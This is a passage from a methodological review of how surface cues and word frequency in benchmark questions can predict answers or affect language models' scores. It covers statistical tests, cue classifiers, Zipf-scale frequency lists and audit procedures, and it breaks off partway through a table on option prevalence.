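Collecting more questions in the same way doesn't remove a word's lean toward one answer. Gardner and colleagues show this with a simple model of a biased writer. The writer starts from balanced questions but, whenever a certain word appears with the answer "no", discards the question with probability r and draws another. Among the remaining questions with that word, the share with the answer "yes" is 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.1, that share is 52.6% however many questions the person writes. With 100 such questions,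 z is about 0.5, which is too small to notice. With 10,000, z is 5.3 and the word is significant even under the corrected test.

They also applied the test to the stems of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and found that many words leaned toward "yes". But they measured the lean against an even split, and if a benchmark has more "yes" than "no" answers overall, ordinary words will lean toward "yes" for that reason alone. Setting p0 to the overall share of "yes" answers would separate this effect from any lean specific to a word.

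### Is every such word a fault?

Gardner and colleagues argue that, in a test of language understanding, *any* link between a single word and the answer is suspect. Their example is a test that asks whether a film review is positive. "Amazing" appears mostly in positive reviews, but it can also follow "not" or be sarcastic. A competent reader uses the rest of the sentence to work out how the word is meant. A program that only looks for "amazing" has learned what reviewers tend to write, which is useful for sorting real reviews but doesn't show that the program understands them.

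Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that almost no dataset could meet this standard. He builds a toy grammar that produces sentences such as "the pizza was amazing" and works out when no word would be linked to the sentiment. Even if reviewers like all foods equally, this requires negated sentences to be exactly as common as plain ones in both positive and negative reviews. People don't write like that, so words can be linked to sentiment even when no one was careless or biased.

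Eisenstein instead asks what happens when the word changes. If reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" and "amazing" will both be more common in positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentence positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative, so only the link with "pizza" is a coincidence in the data. Researchers can't tell the two apart by counting words, so they have to use knowledge of the language and the task.

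*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) makes a similar distinction and applies it to negation. A director's name is irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so a good model should ignore it, but even a perfect reader has to use the word "not". If a text says that a difference compounds to a hefty sum over time, then "the difference will not grow" contradicts it, and deleting "not" removes the contradiction. A model that changes its answer when "not" is deleted may therefore be reading correctly. It goes wrong when it uses "not" and ignores everything else.

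Removing the links between single words and labels may also not be enough. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) give an example with four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can memorize the four pairs without understanding them, and it will then mislabel "not very good". Balancing the pairs creates the same problem with triples, and a dataset balanced for every combination of words leaves a model nothing to learn. They add that some links are worth learning, such as the assumption that people are happy to receive a gift.

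These last two objections apply mainly to training data. Models don't need to learn from a benchmark used only for testing, so it can be balanced more strictly. The strict standard also makes more sense for questions that must be answered from supplied evidence, such as a photograph. If "red" predicts "yes" across a set of questions about photographs, the set is flawed, whatever "red" means. For other kinds of questions, a flagged word is a reason to read the questions that contain it.

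### Combining many words

Pacchiardi and colleagues looked for combinations of weak cues in their nineteen fixed-label benchmarks. They converted each prompt into numbers in thirteen ways. Twelve of these *feature sets* record n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads). The twelve sets cover every combination of three choices:

- single items only, or single items and pairs
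- whole words, or the tokens used by the language model GPT-2
- a count of each n-gram, a simple record of whether it is present, or a weighted count that gives less importance to n-grams found throughout the benchmark

The thirteenth set measures how hard the prompt is to read and how varied its vocabulary is, using formulas such as the Flesch Reading Ease score. It does not track which words appear.

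For each set, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained a *logistic regression* classifier. This method gives every feature a weight for or against each label, adds up the weights for a prompt, and converts the totals into probabilities. It can combine hundreds of weak cues, but it can't follow a legal argument or work out what caused an event. If it predicts the answers to new questions, those answers can be found without the skill the benchmark is meant to test. They trained the classifiers on one part of each benchmark, chose the settings on another, and measured performance on a third.

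Accuracy is hard to compare across benchmarks with between two and seven labels, so they used *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the classifier's accuracy and Pe is the accuracy expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 1 means it is always correct. On a balanced yes-or-no benchmark, 60% accuracy gives a kappa of 0.2 and 80% gives 0.6. With five equally common labels, 36% accuracy gives 0.2. The usual way of calculating Pe accounts for how common each label is, so a classifier that always gives the most common answer gets a kappa of 0.

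Pacchiardi and colleagues treat a kappa above 0.2 as small but detectable agreement, and nine of the nineteen benchmarks passed that threshold. Kappa was consistently above 0.6 on Corporate Lobbying (a legal benchmark) and SpaceNLI (which tests reasoning about space), but close to zero or negative on some of the others. Language models' scores were spread similarly on benchmarks with high and low kappa, so the predictable benchmarks weren't simply the easy ones.

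Plain counts worked better than weighted ones, probably because the weighting reduces the influence of common words, which carried much of the information. Pacchiardi and colleagues chose the best of thirteen feature sets for each of nineteen benchmarks, and for nine benchmarks they chose readability and vocabulary measures. A check limited to particular words could therefore miss differences in style, although even the best of the thirteen sets can be a poor predictor.

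The classifiers used the whole prompt, which in the sentence-pair benchmarks includes the premise as well as the hypothesis. A high kappa therefore shows that simple features of the text predict the answer, but not that the fault is in the stem, the part that asks the question. Testing that would require a separate classifier for the stem.

### Do language models do better on the predictable questions?

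Pacchiardi and colleagues then compared how 44 language models did on the test questions that the best classifier had answered correctly and on those it had got wrong. They kept only the benchmarks with a kappa of at least 0.2, and tested whether each company's models did better on the questions the classifier had got right. Because they ran eleven tests, they adjusted the p-values with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. This is more lenient than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results, rather than the chance of getting any false alarms at all.

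| Company | Models | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 4 | 0.007 | 0.059 |
| OpenAI | 18 | 0.011 | 0.059 |
| Mistral AI | 2 | 0.027 | 0.089 |
| Writer | 2 | 0.033 | 0.089 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Aleph Alpha | 3 | 0.108 | 0.199 |
| 01-AI | 2 | 0.336 | 0.528 |
| Google | 2 | 0.393 | 0.541 |
| TII UAE | 2 | 0.474 | 0.579 |
| AI21 Labs | 2 | 0.679 | 0.682 |
| Cohere | 2 | 0.682 | 0.682 |

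They call the results for Meta, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Writer moderate evidence, and those for Anthropic and Aleph Alpha weaker evidence. After the adjustment, no company's p-value is below 0.05, the most common threshold for significance.

Models from the companies with high p-values, near the bottom of the table, may still use cues in the wording. Many of these companies had only two models in the study, tested on five benchmarks, while OpenAI had 18, each tested on at least 12. A model could also be using cues that these classifiers didn't cover.

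The low p-values also don't prove that a model used the cues, since the predictable questions may be easier. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt this explanation because only some models showed the pattern, but they say that experiments that change the questions are needed to settle the matter. Some models also showed large gaps on benchmarks where the classifiers had done badly, which suggests that part of the difference is noise. The study dates from October 2024, so it is not direct evidence about the models in use now.

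### Cues in newer benchmarks

Researchers have since found simple cues in other kinds of benchmarks. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) examined the two-option version of TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The classifier, which had no access to the question, was also a logistic regression, but it used only six features of each answer: the number of negations, whether the answer opens with one, the rate of hedging words, the length in words, the average word length, and the variety of vocabulary.

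Across 790 pairs, the classifier labeled individual answers as correct or incorrect with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the count of negations, its accuracy fell to 62.5%. Joshi and colleagues' distinction matters here because the questions are about misconceptions, so the true answer is often "no, that doesn't happen", and Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that the negation may belong there. But if a model can score well by preferring negative sentences, that is still a problem for a test of truthfulness.

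They also ran the classifier on thirteen other benchmarks and compared them by *AUC*, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing would score 0.5. TruthfulQA scored 0.715. HaluEval QA, which tests whether models can spot invented answers, scored 0.973, mainly because its invented answers averaged 11.2 words and its true ones 2.3. MedHallu, a medical test of the same type, scored 0.821. BoolQ, at 0.525, and the commonsense benchmark PIQA, at 0.509, were close to chance. A low score rules out only these six features, so particular words could still be cues.

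Most of these cues are in the answers, but Mullick and Tüzün (2026) found them in the questions in *Knowing the Store*. They studied whether an AI assistant can tell, from a brief summary of its stored memories, that a memory relevant to a question is out of date, such as a plan for a hike that the user later cancelled. Classifiers could recover the labels from the wording of the original questions alone.

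They then wrote 148 questions and asked each one about three versions of the same memory store. For a question about a hike, for example, the hike is still on in one version, the user has cancelled it in another, and it was never planned in the third. The question's wording is identical each time, so a model that sees only the question can do no better than chance. This works even against cues that nobody has found, as do Niven and Kao's mirrored arguments.

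## How is the rarity of a question's words measured?

The significance tests in the previous section reveal little about a word that appears in only two or three questions, but rare words could still be a cue as a group. If a yes-or-no benchmark used more technical vocabulary in questions whose answer was "yes", a model could learn to answer "yes" to anything that sounds technical, even if no single term appeared often enough for the tests to detect. To check for this, researchers need to know how rare each word is in ordinary language, not just in the benchmark.

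Word-frequency lists show how rare a word is. To make one, someone collects a large body of text (a *corpus*), counts how often each word occurs, and divides each count by the total number of words.

### The Zipf scale

Word frequencies span an enormous range. In Speer's *wordfreq*, a free Python library for looking them up, "the" occurs about 54 million times per billion words and "zipf" about 31 times. Logarithms make such numbers easier to handle. Psychologists used to take the logarithm of a word's frequency per million words, but this is negative for any word that occurs less than once per million, and some users avoided words with negative values. To fix this, van Heuven, Mandera and colleagues (2014), in *SUBTLEX-UK*, proposed counting per billion words. They named the scale after George Kingsley Zipf, an American linguist who studied how word frequencies are distributed:

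Zipf frequency = log10(occurrences per billion words)

A one-point difference means that one word is ten times as common as the other. The examples below come from their own list, with values rounded to whole numbers.

| Zipf frequency | Roughly how often | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Once per 100 words | have, this, you |
| 6 | Once per 1,000 | great, should, work |
| 5 | Once per 10,000 | bedroom, drive, period |
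| 4 | Once per 100,000 | dirt, fantasy, muffin |
| 3 | Once per million | beanstalk, dumpling, perpetrator |
| 2 | Once per 10 million | doorkeeper, neckwear, outsized |
| 1 | Once per 100 million | antifungal, farsighted, proofread |

Van Heuven and colleagues place the boundary between rare and common words somewhere between 3 and 4. A rare word in this sense needn't be obscure. "Proofread" is rare, for example, but most adults know what it means. About 80% of the different words in the list occur less than once per million.

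### How wordfreq works

For English, wordfreq combines seven kinds of text: Wikipedia, subtitles, news, books, web pages, Twitter and Reddit. For each word, it discards the highest and lowest of the seven frequencies and averages the rest, so a word that is popular only on Twitter doesn't look common in general.

The library has two English lists. The small one contains words that occur at least once per million words of text. There are about 30,000 of these, according to the blog of ConceptNet, a project that uses wordfreq. "Almanac" and "giraffes" are slightly too rare to be included. The large list, the default for English, includes words that occur as rarely as once per 100 million, which is a Zipf frequency of 1.

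Any word missing from the list scores 0, so no word scores between 0 and 1 on the large list, or between 0 and 3 on the small one. For example, "zipf" scores 1.49 on the large list and 0 on the small one. A score of 0 literally means once per billion words, but the library returns it for any unlisted string, whether that is a real word, a misspelling or random letters.

In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested compressed language models on 429 rare words, six of which scored 0. A language model had suggested the words, so some might have been invented. The researchers confirmed that all six were real by finding them in both WordNet, a database of English words and meanings, and an old dictionary's word list. Anyone auditing a benchmark can check words that score 0 in the same way. Setting the library's "minimum" option to 1 also removes the jump on the large list.

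SUBTLEX-UK adds 1 to every count to avoid zeros, and adjusts the total to match. A word that never occurs in the corpus then gets a score of 0.70. In the much smaller set of subtitles from programs for preschool children, an absent word gets 2.23, because absence from a small corpus is weaker evidence that a word is rare.

The result also depends on what counts as a word. Wordfreq has separate entries for "cafe" (4.09) and "café" (3.75), so an accent can change a stem's score. Different forms of a verb also have separate frequencies. In *FreqBLiMP*, a grammar test with versions in common and rare words, White and Arase (2026) look up "walks", "walked" and "walking" separately. *MORFES* (2026), a test of Greek word endings, adds up the frequencies of several forms of each verb. The total makes sense for testing whether someone knows the verb, but it can hide an unusual form.

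Compounds need more care. If a user looks up something that wordfreq splits into two words, the library estimates a combined frequency f from the frequencies of the parts, f1 and f2:

1/f = 1/f1 + 1/f2

The estimate for two words that each have a Zipf frequency of 4 is 3.7. If the words were unrelated, multiplying their frequencies would give −1, or once per ten billion words. The estimate is never more than about 0.3 below the value of the rarer word. This is reasonable for "New York", which scores 5.32, because its parts often occur together, but the estimate is far too high for parts that hardly ever do. "Owl-flavored" scores 3.3, or about twice per million words, which would make it more common than "dumpling".

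An auditor can avoid these estimates by splitting each stem with the library's own tokenizer and looking up the pieces separately. "Owl-flavored" then counts as two ordinary words, so the result doesn't reflect how unusual the combination is, but it also doesn't rely on a made-up frequency.

### Why the data stop at 2021

Speer no longer updates the word counts, which describe language up to about 2021. A note that Tesio reposted as *Why wordfreq will not be updated* gives Speer's reasons. One is that text written by language models now fills much of the web, so new counts would no longer show how people write. For instance, ChatGPT used "delve" so often that the word's overall frequency rose about tenfold, or one point on the Zipf scale. Another is that Twitter and Reddit stopped offering their data freely.

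The name "ChatGPT" dates from 2022, so it isn't in the data and would score 0. Words that existed in 2021 but became popular later keep their old, low values. A new benchmark about technology can therefore seem to contain many rare words even though its readers see them every day. Recounting words from recent web pages would add the new terms, but also the machine-written text that Speer wanted to keep out. For most audits, it is simpler to keep the old list and check the words that score 0 by hand.

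The cutoff also affects years. Wordfreq estimates the frequency of a numeral from its number of digits, its first digit and whether it looks like a year. It treats all years from 2019 to 2039 as the present. "2022" scores 4.71, "1922" scores 3.91 and "1022" scores 2.11, so a question about the eleventh century can appear to contain a rare word just because it gives a date.

### Subtitles and training data

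The best corpus depends on whether the audit is about people or models. SUBTLEX-UK lists word frequencies from 201 million words of subtitles, broadcast on nine BBC channels between 2010 and 2012. These frequencies are better at predicting how quickly British people recognize words than those from the British National Corpus, a collection of mostly written text. There are also SUBTLEX lists for American English and other languages. But television dialogue contains little specialist vocabulary, so a subtitle list can make an ordinary term from a chemistry course look rare. Zotos and colleagues used textbooks as well as Wikipedia to measure how prevalent exam answers were, because textbooks are closer to what students read.

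The ideal corpus for a model is the text it was trained on. *Infini-gram* (2024) lets researchers count any sequence of words in several large public training corpora, including Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4, through a website or a programming interface. A researcher can look up "owl-flavored" as a phrase and get an actual count. To convert the count to a Zipf frequency, the researcher divides it by the size of the corpus in billions of words and takes the base-10 logarithm. For example, a word that occurs 1,400 times in 1.4 trillion words occurs once per billion, so its Zipf frequency is 0.

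For the Pythia models, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used infini-gram to count words in their training data, the Pile. Researchers can't do this for commercial models whose training data are secret, so they have to assume that a public corpus is similar enough. White and Arase found some support for this assumption. They measured the probabilities that ten models with downloadable weights assigned to grammatical sentences, and averaged the results per word. For every base model they plotted, sentences became less probable as the wordfreq values of their words fell, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 (1 would mean identical order).

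Word counts don't measure how familiar an idea is, because words with the same meaning, such as "flu" and "influenza", are counted separately. Zotos and colleagues therefore measured prevalence by comparing meanings rather than exact words.

### Three measures for a stem

A stem contains many words, so researchers summarize their Zipf frequencies. The *mean Zipf frequency* is the average over all the words. The *minimum frequency* is the Zipf frequency of the rarest word. The *rare-word rate* is the share of words below a chosen threshold, such as a Zipf frequency of 3.

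These two stems ask roughly the same thing:

- Should you have this great drive for work?
- Should you have this outsized drive for work?

The two stems are slightly stilted because every word comes from the examples that van Heuven and colleagues published. The rounded values are 7 for "you", "have", "this" and "for", 6 for "should", "great" and "work", 5 for "drive", and 2 for "outsized". Each stem has eight words, and the values add up to 51 for the first and 47 for the second.

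| Measure | Stem with "great" | Stem with "outsized" |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Zipf frequency | 6.38 | 5.88 |
| Minimum frequency | 5 | 2 |
| Rare-word rate (below 3) | 0% | 12.5% |

"Outsized" is about 10,000 times rarer than "great", but the mean falls by only half a point because the other seven words are the same. *Adam's Law* (Lu, Z.L. and colleagues, 2026) measures a sentence's frequency by the geometric mean, which is the Kth root of the product of its K word frequencies. The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, so on the Zipf scale this measure equals the mean Zipf frequency. A drop of half a point means that the geometric mean falls to about a third of what it was.

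The minimum shows the change most clearly, but it depends heavily on stem length. If each word in a benchmark independently has a 5% chance of being rare, an eight-word stem has a 34% chance of containing at least one rare word, and a 40-word stem 87%. Longer stems therefore tend to have lower minimums even if their vocabulary is no more difficult. The rare-word rate doesn't have this bias, but it is coarse for short stems. In an eight-word stem, a single rare word raises the rate from 0% to 12.5%.

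### What changes the rare-word rate

The threshold matters a great deal. For the same two stems, the rate changes as follows:

| Words count as rare below | Stem with "great" | Stem with "outsized" |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 12.5% |
| 5.5 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 6.5 | 50% | 50% |

The difference between the stems disappears at the lowest and highest thresholds. There is no agreed threshold for rarity. *MORFES* treats values of 3 or below as rare, 4 or above as common, and the rest as transitional. White and Arase use separate bands of 3.5–5.5, 2.4–3.2 and 1.2–2.2, with gaps between them so that words near a boundary don't blur the comparison. Some older research uses rank instead. Singh and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Hayes and Ahrens, who counted words outside the 10,000 most common in English. They found 53 to 68 per thousand words in adult books, magazines and newspapers,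 but only 23 in prime-time television and 17 in conversations between college graduates.

Common grammatical words also lower the rate. White and Arase vary only nouns, verbs and adjectives, excluding names. If we count only "have", "outsized", "drive" and "work", the second stem's rate at a threshold of 3 doubles to 25%, and the difference between the two means doubles to one point.

Names and numerals can have the opposite effect. A ten-word stem with two unusual surnames has a rate of at least 20%, although a reader may not need to know anything about either person. By wordfreq's values, adding "1022" to the stem with "great" would raise its rate from 0% to 11%, while adding "2022" would leave it at 0%. It is best to calculate the rate both with and without names and numerals. If removing them eliminates a difference in rate between "yes" and "no" questions, the cue may be the people or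 periods the questions are about.

The measure also changes if researchers count the tokens a model reads instead of words. Tokenizers tend to split rare words into more pieces than common words of similar length. If one split "outsized" into "out" and "sized", the stem would have nine units instead of eight, and if both pieces were common, its rare-word rate would fall to 0%. Researchers can also measure *fertility*, the average number of tokens per word, which would be 9/8, or about 1.13. But different models split words differently, so one stem would have several scores, which is why the study of the Pythia models counted whole words. Fertility also partly reflects how a tokenizer was built, so it isn't a good substitute for frequency.

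### Auditing a benchmark

An auditor should choose the word list, the threshold, and how to treat names, numerals and missing words before looking at the answers. Otherwise it is easy to try several thresholds and report the one with the biggest difference. Making many comparisons also requires a correction like those in the previous section. Singh and colleagues made 436 comparisons in their study of compressed models, and 127 were significant before correction and 95 afterwards.

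The auditor then calculates the three measures for every stem and compares them between groups. In a fixed-label benchmark, the auditor groups stems by their correct answer, such as "yes" or "no". When the options vary between questions, this grouping isn't possible, so the auditor can instead compare questions that models answer correctly without the image with those they get wrong. However, a difference between these groups may reflect the questions' difficulty rather than a cue to the correct answer.

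Suppose three "yes" stems have rare-word rates of 0%, 10% and 20%, and three "no" stems have rates of 0%, 0% and 10%. The averages are 10% and 3.3%, a difference of 6.7 percentage points. Dividing this difference by the typical spread within the groups, 8.2 points, gives a standardized difference, called Cohen's d, of 0.82. Researchers can use Cohen's d to compare results for measures with different units.

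The auditor can also calculate the AUC, as Namjoo and colleagues did, by pairing each "yes" stem with each "no" stem, which gives nine pairs. The "yes" stem has the higher rate in five pairs, the two are tied in three, and the "no" stem is higher in one. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is 6.5/9, or 0.72. An AUC of 0.28 would be just as informative, because it is equally far from the 0.5 of random guessing, but rare words would then point to "no". Six stems are far too few for a real audit, so an auditor should also report a confidence interval.

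Even a large difference in rare-word rates between "yes" and "no" questions may come entirely from their subjects. For example, a benchmark might have 100 medical questions, all with a rare-word rate of 20%, and 100 history questions, all with a rate of 5%. If the answer is "yes" to 80 of the medical questions and 20 of the history ones, the average rate is 17% for "yes" questions and 8% for "no" questions, even though there is no difference within either subject. A model could still exploit this pattern by using the subject as a cue. Replacing rare words with common ones wouldn't remove that cue if the model could still recognize a medical question.

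The source of the questions can mislead in the same way, since printed text has far more rare words than conversation. The simplest fix is to compare stems only within the same subject, source and range of lengths, and then average the results. White and Arase similarly average within each of their 67 types of grammar question first, so that no type dominates.

With enough questions, a logistic regression can handle all of these controls together:

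log(p / (1 − p)) = b0 + b1 × rare-word rate + b2 × length + subject + source

Here p is the probability that the answer is "yes", and the last two terms adjust for each subject and source. If b1 is close to zero, the rare-word rate adds little once the other features are known. The auditor can then measure how much the rate improves the prediction by fitting the model with and without it and comparing the two AUCs on held-out questions.

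The strictest control is to compare two versions of the same question, one in common words and one in rare words. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 20 paraphrases of each question in a set of math problems and kept the most common and the rarest wording. Three annotators then checked that both versions kept the original meaning. Only 738 of the 1,319 questions passed, so using paraphrases without this check risks changing the meaning as well as the vocabulary. These pairs can show whether a model's response changes with the rarity of the words, but not whether the original benchmark contains a cue, because both versions have the same answer.

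## Does word frequency predict which answer is right, or only how hard the question is?

Word frequency could affect the score on a multiple-choice benchmark in three ways:

- Rare words in the stem may go with a particular answer, which a model could learn to give whenever a stem sounds technical.
- Rare words in the stem may make the question harder to read, so a model gets it wrong even though it would have known the answer in plainer words.
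- The key may be more common than the distractors, so a model can score points by choosing the most familiar option.

A question's wording gives a model a shortcut if the words in the stem predict the answer, or if the correct option stands out by using more common words than the others. Difficult wording doesn't help a model find the correct option, but it distorts comparisons between questions. If a benchmark's law questions use rarer words than its history questions, a model may look worse at law than it is.

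### The same problem in common and rare words

Lu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on difficulty. They paraphrased the same questions in common and rare wording and tested models on both versions. They used math problems, which ask for a number, and multiple-choice commonsense questions.

| Model | Math, rare words | Math, common words | Commonsense, rare words | Commonsense, common words |
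|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.55% | 71.54% | 70.43% | 72.35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.70% | 68.70% | 67.47% | 69.74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.49% | 88.75% | 75.30% | 77.04% |

In math, the gap is about eight points for every model, or roughly 60 of the 738 problems. On the 575 commonsense questions, it is about two points, or 10 to 13 questions. All three models moved in the same direction, but a difference this small could be luck for any one of them. For example, if 41 of a model's answers changed, with 26 improving and 15 getting worse, the net gain would be 11 questions. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than one time in ten.

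Rare wording could also lower scores by changing a question's meaning. All three annotators had to be sure that the meaning was unchanged, so this is unlikely to explain the whole gap in math, although even a small slip, such as dropping the word "each", can change the answer to an arithmetic problem. Lu and colleagues describe this check for the math and translation sets but not for the commonsense questions, so a change in meaning is harder to rule out as the cause of the smaller gap there.

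Discarding so many problems makes the result harder to generalize. The remaining problems are the ones GPT-4o-mini could reword faithfully in both directions, and they may be simpler than the rest. This doesn't favor either wording, since both versions come from the same problems, but the gap between them could be larger or smaller on the full set.

A more serious weakness is that frequency wasn't the only thing that changed. The instructions to GPT-4o-mini called for "more complex" words in one version and "simpler" ones in the other. The rare versions of the math problems averaged 6.35 on a formula that estimates the American school grade needed to read a text, while the common versions averaged 4.36. Lu and colleagues point out that this grade is only weakly correlated with word frequency in their data (−0.08), but the two sets of problems still differ by about two grades on average.

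A separate test, in which models translated English sentences into other languages, did control for sentence structure. Among 144 pairs with equally complex structure, the common wording still scored 4.78 points higher on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. This result isn't decisive either, because the reference translates the original sentence, and a faithful translation of an unusual synonym may not match it.

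Lu and colleagues also report that whenever a model solved a math problem written in rare words, it also solved the version in common words. DeepSeek-V3 solved 59 problems in common words that it missed in rare words, and there were none where the reverse happened. This is surprising because rewording questions usually makes a model miss at least a few that it previously got right.

Complicated, unfamiliar wording probably lowered these models' math scores, but word frequency may not have caused all of the loss. The main comparison is also between two rewritten versions, both chosen to be extreme, so it doesn't show how many points models lose on ordinary benchmark questions because of the vocabulary.

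Number frequency may have a similar effect to word frequency. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which Razeghi and colleagues found that models reasoned more accurately about numbers that were common in their training data. So one arithmetic question can be harder for a model than another that needs the same steps.

### Rare words in a grammar test

FreqBLiMP, a grammar test by White and Arase, suggests that rare words alone often do little to lower a model's accuracy. Each item is a pair of sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model gets the item right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing would score 50%. For each of 67 types of grammar question, a program filled in templates to produce 1,000 pairs with common words, 1,000 with rare words and 1,000 with very rare words.

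| Model | Common words | Rare words | Very rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 78.3% | 77.2% | 76.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.6% | 77.5% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7% | 75.1% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9% | 75.3% | 74.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.5% | 78.1% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.1% | 78.2% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 77.3% | 76.9% | 75.7% |

Accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.6 points lower with very rare words than with common ones, although the typical word was more than 100 times rarer. Rare words made both sentences in a pair less probable, so the grammatical one usually remained the more probable of the two. Rare words could likewise make every option in a multiple-choice question less probable without changing how a model ranks them.

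The average loss is small, but losses on some types of item are large. One type involves choosing which verb can be passive, as in "Splicers weren't readjusted" and "Splicers weren't flounced". The choice depends on the fact that people can readjust something but can't flounce it. On one set of passive items, accuracy fell by an average of 14.1 points across six models. Accuracy held up well when a word ending was enough to identify the answer, as when a plural noun needs a plural verb. On one such type it rose by 9.1 points, possibly because the versions with common words contained more misleading word combinations.

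Some of the very rare items were also hard for people. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs from 12 types. On the eight types chosen because models' performance had declined, 15.6% of the speakers' answers were "cannot decide" with common words, compared with 32.5% with very rare ones. When they decided, they were right 97.7% of the time with common words and 87.7% with very rare ones. White and Arase then asked models directly whether each of these sentences was acceptable. The models' accuracy fell by 6.7 points across all the pairs, but by 4.2 points across those that at least two of the three people had answered as intended. Unclear items therefore explain only part of the decline.

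FreqBLiMP has no question stems and needs no factual knowledge, so its results don't transfer directly to exam questions. Its common and rare sentences also differ in meaning, whereas Lu and colleagues reworded the same problem. But together the two studies suggest that a rare word matters most when the answer depends on knowing that word. So a benchmark designer who wants to compare two subjects fairly should worry more about unexplained technical terms than about unusual adjectives.

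### Rare words and obscure subjects

Questions often contain rare words because their subjects are obscure, so a wrong answer may reflect missing knowledge rather than difficult wording. Zong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *COMPARISONQA*, tried to isolate the effect of obscurity by pairing similar things, such as a well-known university and an obscure one. GPT-4o-mini wrote one multiple-choice question for each pair. The two versions of the question have the same four options and differ only in which thing they name, which determines the correct answer.

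The benchmark has about 283,000 of these pairs. GPT-4o answered 93.9% of the questions about well-known things correctly and 85.8% of those about obscure ones. Llama 3 8B, given worked examples in the prompt, scored 75.6% on the well-known things and 61.0% on the obscure ones. Because the questions in a pair differ only in the name, difficult wording can't explain most of this difference. The obscure names may be rarer words, but replacing them with common ones would change what the question is about.

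Zong and colleagues measured how well known something is by counting its links in DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, rather than counting words. An obscure town called "Orange" would therefore count as obscure despite its common name. This is a better way to measure knowledge, but it means the drop isn't an estimate of the effect of rare vocabulary.

Studies that compare easy and hard questions have the same problem. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) tested 24 models on knowledge of the physical world and found that the questions most models got wrong used more frequent words on average than the questions most got right. But the benchmark combines nine tasks, whose average word frequency ranges from 4.76 to 5.70. If models are weak at a task that uses plain language, common words will be associated with wrong answers across the benchmark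 even if word frequency makes no difference within any task.

### Word puzzles and reading passages

A study of Dutch word puzzles found that the frequency of the answer mattered much more than that of the clues. Van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, gave models three short clues to different meanings of one word, with no answer options. For example, the clues for "advocaat" describe a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession. The researchers correlated the features of 200 puzzles with how often 27 model setups, and three people per puzzle, solved them.

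| Frequency of | Correlation with model accuracy | Correlation with human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| The clue words, on average | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| The rarest clue | −0.07 | 0.01 |

With 200 puzzles, a correlation must be at least about 0.14 to be statistically significant. The frequency of a puzzle's rarest clue therefore had no detectable effect on models or people. But the researchers had removed obscure clues when they built the benchmark. If nearly all the remaining clues use familiar words, frequency can make little difference. The word frequencies also come from a million sentences of Dutch news, which is a small sample for measuring rare words.

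A solver that thinks of common words first will do better on puzzles with common answers, but that doesn't help it tell which puzzles those are, so the link between answer frequency and accuracy is not a shortcut. In a multiple-choice question, a common key is a useful cue only if the distractors are less common. Van Noord and Voors can't test this because their puzzles have no distractors.

*What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues, 2022) found no link between a passage's vocabulary and how difficult multiple-choice questions about it were for models. Online workers wrote 4,340 questions about passages from seven sources, ranging from children's stories to graduate entrance exams. The researchers defined difficulty as the gap between human accuracy and the average accuracy of eight models. The correlation between this gap and the average word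 frequency in the passage was only 0.02. Among the questions whose answers people agreed on most, the gap was largest for the children's stories, at 21.1 points, compared with 14.8 for the graduate exams.

This is weaker evidence against an effect than it seems. Sugawara and colleagues measured word frequency in the passage, not the stem, and a few rare words barely change the average for a long passage. If they averaged raw frequencies per million, as their description suggests, the result mostly reflects how often words such as "the" appear. Measuring difficulty as the gap between human and model accuracy can also hide an effect, because the gap stays the same if rare words lower both equally, although the researchers saw similar trends when they used human accuracy alone. The models they tested are also much older and weaker than current ones.

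### Is the most prevalent option usually right?

Frequency in the options is a different matter, because here it can reveal the key. To test this, Zotos and colleagues measured how prevalent the idea behind each option is in a large collection of text. Their method works as follows:

1. Join the options into a single search query, such as "Paris Tallinn Antananarivo", and leave out the stem.
2. Convert the query and every passage in the collection into *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together.
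3. Retrieve the five passages closest to the query.
4. Assign each passage to the option it most resembles. An option's prevalence is its share of the five passages.

If three of the five passages are closest to "Paris", its prevalence is 60%. The researchers chose five because fewer gave unstable results and more made little difference. They used this method on questions from two university courses and on SciQ, the public set of science questions. They calculated how often the key was the most prevalent option, using Wikipedia as the collection.

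| Question set | Questions | Random guessing | Choosing the most prevalent option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsychology, three options | 319 | 33.3% | 34.2% |
| Biopsychology, four options | 278 | 25.0% | 30.9% |
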